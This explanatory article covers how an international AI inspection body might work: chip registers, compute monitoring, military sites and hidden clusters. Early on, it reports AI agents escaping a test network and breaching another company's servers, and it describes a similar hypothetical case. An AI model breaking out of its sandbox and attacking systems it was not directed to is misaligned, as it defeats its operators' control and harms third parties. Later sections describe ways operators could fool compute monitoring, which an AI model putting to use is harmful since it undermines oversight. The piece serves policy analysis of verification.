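# What an International AI Body Would Inspect: Misuse and Loss of Control Compared

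## Two reasons to inspect AI

International inspection of artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed way to check that states and companies follow the rules they accept on powerful AI systems. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear plants and account for material to confirm that nobody has turned a civilian program into a weapons program. Advocates want AI inspectors to have similar rights to visit the places where companies and governments build and run AI, examine the machines and files, and question the staff. As of December 2026, no international body has that power. What such a body would inspect depends on which of two assumptions its founders make about where the danger comes from.

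### Misuse and loss of control

The *misuse premise* is the assumption that harm comes from a state, group or person who uses AI for a prohibited purpose. The *loss-of-control premise* is the assumption that an AI system can cause harm by acting outside human control, though nobody intends the harm.

Suppose a group wants to black out a city. It asks an AI model to find weak points in the grid operator's software and plan an attack, and the model does both. The group intends the harm and uses the model as a tool. An inspector who knew in time who was using the model and for what purpose could raise the alarm.

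Suppose a company gives its newest model a hacking exercise inside a closed test network. The model finds a gap, reaches the internet and breaks into another firm's servers, which nobody told it to attack. The exercise is legal, and every employee has permission to be there. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, reports a similar case from July 2026, in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) built by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

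Neither premise covers ordinary accidents. If a program that balances a power grid misreads a sensor and cuts the supply, nobody intended the harm. The program was doing its assigned job badly, and its operators can switch it off and repair it. Loss of control requires more than a malfunction. The system must act beyond the limits its operators set, and it often does so competently.

People who plan for AI emergencies do not always need to distinguish accidents from loss of control. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson, a security scholar at the Brookings Institution, puts deliberate attacks in one category and accidents or unexpected behavior during AI research in another. That is enough for a hotline, since the government at the other end mainly wants to know whether the incident was deliberate. An inspector needs to separate accidents from loss of control, because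 a misread sensor calls for a repair, whereas a model that has escaped its limits once has to be examined for what else it might do.

Experts also disagree about where the line falls. The Russian-language article *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026) reports that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, regards the break-outs of 2026 as engineering failures and not as evidence of a threat to human existence. He did not sign the open letter the article covers, in which 400 scientists from 34 countries asked for an international body to oversee advanced models. The signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, consider the voluntary commitments that American companies gave the White House in September insufficient. Their first practical request is for "air-gapping", the physical separation of a model under test from every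 outside network. Someone who sees the break-outs only as bad engineering has the same reason to want that separation checked, so LeCun's objection is a weak argument against inspecting test networks, though a stronger one against inspecting the models themselves.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn the loss-of-control premise into rules. Written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, it contains a draft treaty that would halt work toward AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until someone can build it safely. No government has backed the treaty. The paper describes the halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers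 did not intend.

Scher and colleagues class AI-assisted bioweapons, cyberattacks and police-state surveillance as harms people do using AI, and they think humanity could probably survive them. They consider a system that could permanently take power from people a graver risk, because nobody could reverse the mistake. Researchers disagree widely about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The question, as they report it, did not separate loss of control from misuse, so the figure is better evidence that researchers are alarmed than that they accept either premise.

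### What there is to inspect

An *object of inspection* is a facility, organization or artifact that inspectors examine. An artifact is a thing or record, such as a chip or a computer file.

AI chips are specialized processors that perform huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 cost of sixteen H100s, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia, at about $500,000. The most advanced models require thousands of chips. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. A *data center* is the building that houses the chips and supplies them with power and cooling.

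A *developer* is a company or state body that builds AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A developer need not own the data center it uses and may be in a different country from it, so an inspector cannot tell from a data center's ownership who is using it. Chinese organizations, for example, can rent computing power in overseas data centers, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on November 16, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

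A model consists largely of *weights*, numbers that determine how it responds. A *training run* is a computation that sets or changes the weights, so programmers do not write the model's behavior line by line. The term covers both the first long computation and later rounds, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). Engineers measure the size of a run in *FLOP* (floating-point operations), the number of calculations it performs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, would need ten million seconds, or nearly four months, for such a run.

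During a training run, developers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model's weights at a given moment. After training, they can use the model, which is called *inference*. Many developers first use a new model inside their own organization, which is called *internal deployment*, and release it to the public later, if at all.

Large models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. At two bytes each, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

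Data centers and chip factories are facilities. Ministries, military units, developers and companies that rent out computing time are organizations. Artifacts include chips, weights, checkpoints, training code, and logs (automatic records of what a machine did). Some are much easier to inspect than others. A large data center draws a noticeable amount of electricity, and an inspector inside it can count the chips. Weights are harder because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, and even an inspector with a full copy cannot determine from it what the model will do. Scher and colleagues stress that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike its training.

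The choice of premise determines when an inspector can clear a site. On the misuse premise, the inspector can clear a *declared* data center, one that the responsible party has reported to the inspecting body, if its records are genuine, its users are authorized, and they use the chips for permitted purposes. On the loss-of-control premise, the inspector must also find out what the model can do, what keeps it within its limits, and whether anyone would notice if it got out. The company with the hacking exercise would have passed a misuse inspection, because it had lawful staff and a legitimate purpose until its model broke into someone else's servers.

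### What exists in December 2026

The checks now in force on AI developers are national, regional or voluntary. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to binding oversight across borders. Libnanews' *AI: Hinton calls for pre-distribution controls* explains that Article 55 of the Act requires suppliers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to run adversarial tests, which are deliberate attempts to make a model fail, and to reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act gives no worldwide body the right to inspect developers. Hinton wants an international authority modelled on drug regulation, to which companies would submit evidence of a model's benefits and harms before releasing it. This would catch much misuse, but it would come too late for a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it.

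Some governments have also asked for an institution. On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call that 22 leaders endorsed, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked members of the United Nations (UN) to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to judge the risks. The call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), more than 30 leaders had endorsed it by the end of October, but neither the United States nor China was among the original signatories.

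Two days after the launch, on September 23, the UN Security Council met at France's initiative and heard from the heads of companies that such an institution would presumably inspect. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, warned of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons and of models becoming too capable for their developers to control. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he asked for common global standards for testing models for both misuse and loss-of-control risks. He also sought agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, stronger evaluation and verification, and international reporting of serious incidents, as Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported. A ban on AI-made bioweapons addresses misuse, while common testing standards would help with both risks. But such standards establish only what testers should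 measure, and governments would still have to decide whether outsiders may enter a laboratory to test models.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, described the dangers a little differently. *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"*, in The New Republic, reports that he thought AI could go very badly in two ways, through loss of control or through the concentration of power in a few hands. The second counts as misuse if the rules forbid using AI that way, but the people misusing the model might then include the developer's own managers or the government that is supposed to regulate them.

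The United States opposed a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global governance structure, according to KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*. He argued that international bodies should share best practices and help countries build their own capacity, because nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. That is a fair warning about inspectors who lack expertise, but it does less to show that national regulators are enough, since a regulator in one country cannot see inside another country's laboratories. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the same meeting that no member of the Council could contain the threat alone. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards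 when his country chairs the G20 in 2027, and France called for an international framework. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cooperation across borders.

An inspecting body that left out the United States and China would miss most of the development of the strongest models, so talks between the two countries are particularly important. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. On November 10, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that technical-level conversations had taken place but that he had nothing to announce, according to *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (IANS).

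Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump afterwards announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content, their timing or how the two countries would apply them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* found no public explanation from either government of how anyone would monitor compliance.

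The dialogue has therefore produced nothing public on inspection. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings calls an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The incident channel would not provide inspection either, because it would carry only what each government knew and chose to share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring companies to report serious incidents, and then to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

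Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. They proposed to reach the treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. An incident channel or an exchange of testing methods could belong to that first stage. The full agreement would go much further, forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have ongoing physical access to the chips inside those facilities.

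## Diversion of declared chips

An inspecting body would probably begin with AI chips, because they are expensive physical objects that inspectors can count. Once a country has declared its chips, the worry is *diversion*, which means moving declared chips or computing time to an undeclared or prohibited use. A company could truck a thousand chips to another building, or leave every chip in its rack and run a forbidden job overnight. Proposals for inspecting AI chips borrow heavily from the methods of nuclear inspectors, who have long experience with missing material.

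### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear accounting works much like stocktaking in a warehouse. *The Agency's Safeguards System* (IAEA, 1968) sets out the basic procedure for nuclear material that a state has agreed to place under inspection. Before a plant receives any of this material, the state submits the plant's design, and the IAEA checks whether inspectors will be able to do their work there. The state and the IAEA then agree on what records the plant must keep. The state uses those records to compile regular reports of the material received, sent out, used and still in stock, with its composition, physical form and location. Inspectors audit the reports and verify the actual amounts of material.

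The stock report is now called a *physical inventory listing*. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes it as a complete, itemized list of the material in one facility or accounting area. The IAEA uses it to calculate a *material balance*. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 80 and ships 60, it should end with 520. If inspectors find 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for.

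Missing material need not mean theft, since powder sticks to pipes and scales are imprecise. The 1968 rules allow for this. A state must send a special report without delay if it has good reason to believe that losses exceed the normal operating and handling losses the IAEA has accepted for that plant. The state has two weeks to report transfers that need no advance notice but significantly change a plant's stock.

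The IAEA also has to decide which amounts are too small to matter, which requires a common measure for materials of different strength. Under the 1968 rules, a state can ask it to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment, and less enriched uranium at its weight multiplied by five times the square of its enrichment. Either five kilograms of 20 percent uranium or 80 kilograms of 5 percent uranium would use up the whole allowance. Material that would need much more processing before it could be used in a weapon therefore counts for little.

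### A register of chips

For chips, the H100-equivalent serves the same purpose as that formula. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues defines it as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI.

The draft defines a group of chips broadly so that owners cannot easily evade its limit of 16 H100-equivalents by splitting their chips up. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, if the machines holding them can exchange more than 25 gigabits of data per second, or if they work on the same job through a network. Three standard servers with eight H100s each in one building make a group of 24, which exceeds the limit. A separate limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the group's total memory is meant to hinder training spread over many small groups.

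Article V of the draft gives each country 120 days to find its chip groups, bring them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register lists each group's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the treaty's technical body to approve the move, which inspectors may watch. For many domestic moves, this is stricter than the IAEA's two-week reporting rule, which can allow reports after the move. This makes sense because a chip can be in use within hours of arriving, whereas most nuclear material needs processing before it can be used in a weapon.

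Broken chips stay on the register until inspectors have overseen their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand working chips as broken and sell them. The IAEA similarly removes nuclear material from its books only under set conditions, for example when it has determined that the material has been consumed or diluted beyond use.

Chips are in one way easier to account for than plutonium. They come in whole numbers, so an honest site's records should match its stock exactly, with no allowance for the plutonium residue left in pipes. Inspectors also don't need to see every chip, because they can pick serial numbers at random and ask to see only those. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 declared chips are missing, each pick has a 1 percent chance of landing on a missing chip, and about 300 picks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If only 16 are missing, inspectors must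 check about 17,000 chips for the same chance.

The sum assumes that nobody has filled the empty slots with cheap chips bearing copied numbers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests tracking random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, video cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. The paper, which surveys more than 20 ways to check compliance with AI rules, is a working paper from the American research organization RAND and had not been peer reviewed. It also recommends another IAEA practice, verifying a building's design during construction, so that a data center has no hidden rooms for undeclared machines.

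No such register exists, and Krawec does not expect one soon. She took 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate national nuclear programs and looked for two AI counterparts to each, one for model development and one for computing hardware. She then assessed how technically complex each counterpart would be, whether it would need cooperation between countries, who would be willing to use it, and how soon it could start. A public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping data scored high because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers scored in the middle.

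Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating. In her version, a developer or data center operator would file a confidential report listing its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. She calls the idea "conceptually sound", but nobody has the power to make companies submit the list. A treaty of the kind Scher and colleagues propose would create that authority. Her rating is therefore a good guide to what could happen in the next year or so, but a much weaker guide to how well inventories would work once a body could demand them.

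National regulators could begin without waiting for a treaty. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments first collect usage reports from the largest data centers in their own territory and later send inspectors to check the reports against the machines. An international agency could then check the national systems. Governments could refuse advanced chips to companies that did not cooperate. This approach avoids Krawec's objection, but each government would have to vouch for its own companies until the international agency exists.

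### From the factory to the data center

A register contains only what owners report, so inspectors need something to compare it with. Krawec attributes much of the IAEA's success to this kind of comparison. The agency checks state reports against its own inspection results, and checks both against open sources and information from other governments.

The best independent record of chips would come from the factories that make them. Article VI of the draft treaty would have inspectors follow each new AI chip through production, testing, packaging, assembly into a server, sale and installation in a declared facility. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could then compare the number of chips delivered to a country with the number it registers. If factory records show 50,000 chips delivered and the country registers 48,000 new ones, 2,000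 are missing.

However, some of the missing chips might be legal, because the draft lets people keep small groups outside declared facilities. The 2,000 could be in 125 separate groups of 16. A national chip balance could therefore have an innocent shortfall, like the one caused by powder in the pipes, and someone planning a diversion could try to hide inside it. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales and to notice when small groups combine. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip sale but left it out, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain once the larger groups are registered. If many did remain, the registration rule would be the obvious addition.

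Few companies can make advanced AI chips, which helps the inspectors. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the market for making the most advanced processors, and that the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print them. Two or three companies dominated the market for the special fast memory. Belfield compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. These figures date from 2024 and 2025, and Scher and colleagues noted that China was building its own supply chain. Inspectors could track chips made there only if China let them into the factories.

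The draft treaty has stricter rules for chip-making equipment than for chips. Member countries could normally sell chips to one another, but selling manufacturing equipment would require the agreement of every member of the executive council, which would at first be the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that chips age within a few years, while a country that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could keep producing chips for much longer.

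A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles set a precedent for monitoring what leaves a factory. It allowed American and Soviet inspectors to weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants. Recognizing a missile from the outside is easier than working out what a chip does, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large, fast memory and their specialized circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI.

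Factory monitoring doesn't cover chips sold before it began. Baker and colleagues think owners could document the past movements of many of these chips, but some will have been smuggled or ended up at sites no government has declared. Finding those requires other methods.

### What the chips are running

Even if inspectors have counted every chip, an operator could still run a prohibited job overnight on declared ones. Article VII of the draft treaty would therefore require countries to accept continuous on-site checks of how declared chips are being used. Inspectors could combine cameras, power and network measurements, security features in the chips, and reports from the operator, and they could rerun some of the reported work to see whether the results match. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Under the IAEA's 1968 rules, by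 contrast, inspectors may not tell a plant's staff to carry out any particular operation, and the agency cannot ask a state to stop running a plant without an explicit decision by its governing board.

One of the simpler controls is for inspectors to allow only low-bandwidth connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data during training than during inference, so an operator with slow connections could still run existing models but could hardly train a large new one. Engineers could get around this by finding ways to train with less communication, which is one reason the draft also restricts research on training spread over many locations.

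Belfield describes a check that reveals even less about the operator's business. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. Companies can easily accept this check because the auditor learns only whether a chip is in use, not what it is computing. However, a late response only justifies further inquiry.

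Baker and colleagues examine three technical approaches in more depth, and their assessment describes the position in mid-2025.

The most revealing method uses *security features inside the chip* that together would show inspectors exactly what the chip had calculated. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Inspectors could require software that makes the chip sign a record of each job, stating which program and which data produced which result. Confidential Computing lets inspectors test a developer's model without seeing the model or showing the developer the test.

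Parts of this already existed in 2025. Nvidia and several other designers had built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But Baker and colleagues expected that a determined government could break the existing versions. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such technology. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

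*Network taps* are devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between machines. Inspectors compare the sample with the traffic that the declared job should produce. Because a tap sits outside the chip, both sides can examine it before it is used, and technicians can add some versions to existing data centers. But the easiest taps to install capture only part of the traffic. Capturing everything that chips send each other would require manufacturers to redesign the connecting hardware, which is proprietary and sometimes comes in the same package as the chip. Inspectors would also need the data in unencrypted form or the key to decrypt it. In 2025, nobody had a complete method for proving from the traffic that a cluster had run the declared job and nothing else.

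*Power sensors* and similar instruments measure chips' electricity use, heat and electromagnetic signals from outside. Inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing the chips did, then subtract the work the operator declared. This method is the closest equivalent of the nuclear material balance. Possible signs of undeclared work include declared jobs that take longer than they should, chips that draw more power than those jobs need, and patterns in the readings that do not fit the declared jobs.

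The sensors can be simple, but estimating how much computation a chip has done is difficult. A chip may use less than 1 percent of its computing capacity or around 90 percent, depending on the job and how well engineers have written the program, and there is no simple way to read the figure from a power meter. An operator can exploit this by reporting more computation than it did. It might report the same job twice, or submit a program full of useless calculations that it never performs, and use the time saved for a forbidden run.

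To catch such tricks, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors repeat randomly chosen pieces of the declared work. The operator would hand over two successive checkpoints from a training run, and the inspectors would redo the training between them on computers that both sides trust. If they cannot approximately reproduce the second checkpoint, the declaration is false. Researchers have devised fakes that pass this test and further tests to expose those fakes, but by 2025 they had run only limited experiments. To keep margins of error small, inspectors might need a sensor on every chip, or millions of sensors in all. One sensor per rack of servers would be much cheaper but much less precise.

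Baker and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually make all three approaches work, but that violators could probably evade them until researchers and engineers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programs could start sooner. Moving a thousand chips or falsifying months of records takes accomplices, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

Baker and colleagues designed their methods for computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months, and they warn that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise. This limitation matters for the draft treaty because Scher and colleagues want to control much smaller amounts of computing.

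### How much diversion matters

Whether a thousand missing chips are an emergency depends on how large a training run the rules are meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues set their main prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring from 10²² FLOP. They assume that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than 16-bit and about twice as fast on an H100, and that they reach 50 percent of their top speed. Each chip then performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and the length of a run is

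time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴).

By this calculation, an owner of 16 chips could cross the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP unnoticed in about a week, but would need two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider it tolerable to leave 16 chips unmonitored because a prohibited run would be impractically slow.

If someone diverts 1,000 H100s from a declared site of 100,000, the same formula gives the times below, assuming the chips run at 50 percent utilization at every scale.

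| Diverted chips | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 73 days | 2 years | 200 years | 1,000 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 4 months | 1.6 years |

With 1,000 chips, 1 percent of the site's total, the violator could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the same chips about 16 years, by which time they would be long obsolete. Inspectors would therefore have time to find the missing chips under a treaty that prohibited only runs of the larger size, but under the MIRI draft the violator could finish a prohibited run while they were still looking.

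The register could also miss a 12-day run. An owner who removed the chips the day after an update would have almost 90 days before the next one, enough for seven such runs. So the register alone cannot protect the lower threshold. Inspectors would also need cameras, seals on the server racks or a permanent presence, as the IAEA has at many nuclear sites. Scher and colleagues cite the agency's figures of more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

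Diverted computing time is even harder to notice. If all 100,000 chips stay in place and spend 1 percent of their time on a secret job, the job receives as much computing as it would from 1,000 stolen chips. Because no serial number would be missing, the inspectors would have to find a 1 percent discrepancy in computing use, and nothing in the 2025 assessment of power sensors suggests that they could do so reliably.

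The 10²³ FLOP column corresponds to the draft's separate, lower limit on further training of models that existed before the treaty. Anyone can download many of these models, so a violator could modify one instead of training from scratch. The violator would reach the limit in little more than a day with 1,000 diverted chips, or in about ten weeks with 16. The unmonitored allowance therefore seems to leave a smaller safety margin against modifying an old model than against building a new one.

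Other regulators have set higher thresholds. Belfield reports that by 2024 a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP had emerged as a standard for extra scrutiny, and 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach it. Scher and colleagues chose a much lower figure because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of three each year according to an estimate they cite. If that continued, about five H100s could do next year what 16 can do now, and after three years a single chip would be more than enough. The draft restricts research largely to stop this decline. Without those restrictions, inspectors would have to keep lowering the threshold until it reached ordinary consumer computers.

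### Where the nuclear comparison fails

A missing chip is much weaker evidence of danger than missing plutonium. Plutonium has few innocent uses outside the nuclear industry, and it will be as useful to a bomb maker in ten years as it is today. A missing chip may be running weather forecasts or video games. Whoever took it would also need electricity, data, code, skilled people and many more chips to train a powerful model. A gap in a chip register should therefore lead to an investigation, but by itself it does not show that anyone is building something prohibited.

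A declared chip that is present can be more worrying than one that is missing, because an inventory check would not show that it had been misused. A nuclear inspector who finds every kilogram of plutonium in its sealed vault has learned most of what the visit was for, since that plutonium cannot also be inside a bomb. But using chips does not consume them, so they can spend 12 days on a forbidden training run and return to their declared work without leaving their racks. The finished weights can then leave the building on a portable drive. Only monitoring of computing use could reveal this, and that is the least mature part of the system.

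Even perfect monitoring of computing use would mainly catch people who break the rules, but the break-in at Hugging Face required no stolen chip or hidden training run.

Scher and colleagues would use chip accounting against loss of control mainly to enforce their proposed ban on large training runs. They acknowledge that it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing something dangerous. In August 2025 they thought that checking existing models could wait, because those models did not obviously seem capable enough to do much toward creating superintelligence. The longer governments take to conclude a treaty, the less inspectors can rely on existing models being this limited, and the more they will need to know about the models running on the chips they have counted.

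## Military sites and hidden state programs

Chip accounting works best in commercial data centers, whose owners mainly want to protect trade secrets. Armed forces and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and they have reasons to keep foreigners out even when they follow every rule. Inspectors might have to look for a state's secret AI work in a declared military data center, in a weapon that contains AI, or in a *hidden cluster*, a group of connected chips that the state has not declared.

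### Declared military data centers

At a declared military data center, inspectors would want to count the chips, read the job records and confirm that nobody is training a prohibited model. The state would want to hide its targets, its intercepted messages and the models it uses for hacking. It might also want to hide how heavily it uses the chips, because a sudden increase could reveal a coming operation.

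Article VII of the MIRI draft treaty allows checks to vary with how likely a site's owner is to use the chips for AI and how sensitive the site is. At more sensitive sites, foreign inspectors could have less physical access and rely more on automated equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that an army may own computers that exceed the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents but have nothing to do with AI, and that military and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring. They concede that unequal treatment could weaken the treaty if countries see it as unfair.

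Governments are the data center owners best able to defeat automated monitoring equipment. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to develop remote monitoring that could withstand a capable state. Until then, they would keep inspectors on site or have the chips switched off. A military data center with fewer inspectors would therefore depend on the least mature monitoring tools.

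The draft's rule on switching off chips that inspectors cannot check makes no exception for armies. But any member of the executive council can veto the technical body's decisions. As the council's first members, the United States and China could each block an order to switch off its own army's chips, which no other country could do.

How much this matters depends on what the rules prohibit. The draft bans large training runs, which inspectors can detect using power and network sensors that need not reveal an army's targets. The 1987 missile treaty worked in a similar way. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left the gate. They did not need to go inside. Once the sensors are reliable, less intrusive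 access might be enough to enforce a limit on training.

The draft's lighter access to military sites would not be enough to enforce a ban on a particular use of AI. A model planning an attack on a power grid may use no more electricity than one translating documents, so inspectors would have to see what the model is doing, which is what the state wants to hide. If the danger is misuse, the draft therefore leaves one of the most likely misusers the least inspected. The draft asks countries to avoid keeping AI chips in the same facilities as other computers. This would help a little, because an army that kept them apart could show inspectors its AI chips without showing them everything else.

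### AI inside a weapon

Chip registers are of little use for inspecting AI weapons, because a drone can run its AI on a chip far below the draft's limit, using a legally trained model. Inspectors would want to know which functions the AI controls, and above all whether the drone can fire without a human decision. The state would want to hide almost everything else about the drone, including its sensors, communications and weak points.

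*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that inspectors answer the question by examining only the subsystems of a weapon that matter for the rule. A weapon has many subsystems, such as navigation, communications, targeting and firing. Many experts have assumed that inspectors would need to read all of a weapon's software, since an AI program could be hidden in any part they had not read, but armies are unlikely to agree to that.

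He divides the weapon into two kinds of zone. *Quarantine zones* contain the secret software, usually including the operating system. Inspectors do not look inside them and assume that AI may be running there. *Verification zones* contain the functions that AI must not control, and inspectors can examine the code or hardware in them and trace where its instructions come from. If the order to fire can come only from a human operator, through parts that inspectors can see, the drone passes. If the order could come from a quarantine zone, inspectors must assume that AI could give it. The state can keep its software secret, but it may have to redesign the drone so that the firing command does not pass through that software.

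Inspectors could also look for AI chips and work out which subsystems they control. To detect later changes, they could record a *cryptographic hash* of the approved software, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the software. Or they could attach a device that measures the faint radiation electronics give off while running code, and look for unusual patterns.

Mittelsteadt says engineers still need to establish whether these methods would work in practice, and he assumes a determined, well-funded state could fool them. He considers verification good enough if it exposes a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Software makes even that difficult, because a state could reprogram a whole fleet of drones after the inspectors leave and use it before the next inspection.

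His method suits the understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen about keeping humans involved in military decisions, at least for drones and other machines. It is less suited to a command center where an AI system recommends targets and an officer approves them. Inspectors could trace the order to the officer and still not know whether he or she had evaluated the recommendation before approving it.

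### Finding a hidden cluster

A state with a hidden cluster wants to conceal that the site exists. A single visit cannot give the inspecting body confidence that there is no such site, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from accounting for known ones.

The difficulty depends mainly on the size of the cluster. For each size, the table gives the MIRI authors' judgment of the difficulty, the date by which they expect governments to have registered such clusters, and the time one would need for a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP. The power figures are scaled down from an estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts.

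| H100-equivalents | Power | Finding it | Registered by | Time for a prohibited run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 MW | Easy | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | Probably easy | Day 1 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | Unclear | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.13 MW | Quite difficult below this size | Day 100 | 117 days |

For the two smaller sizes, registration would come just before a cluster could finish a prohibited run. Groups of 16 to 100 chips would take up to two years to register, although Article V gives governments only 120 days. All these dates assume that the national authorities are trying to find the chips, so they would not hold for a government that is hiding its own cluster.

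Satellites are most useful for large sites. Scher and colleagues note that a data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents usually covers a lot of ground, needs its own electrical substation and gives off a distinctive amount of heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) adds that commercial satellites can make out details less than a meter across, including specialized cooling units, and that infrared images could expose a data center disguised as something else. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as only somewhat useful for sites with 1,000 chips and do not count on them at all for sites with 100.

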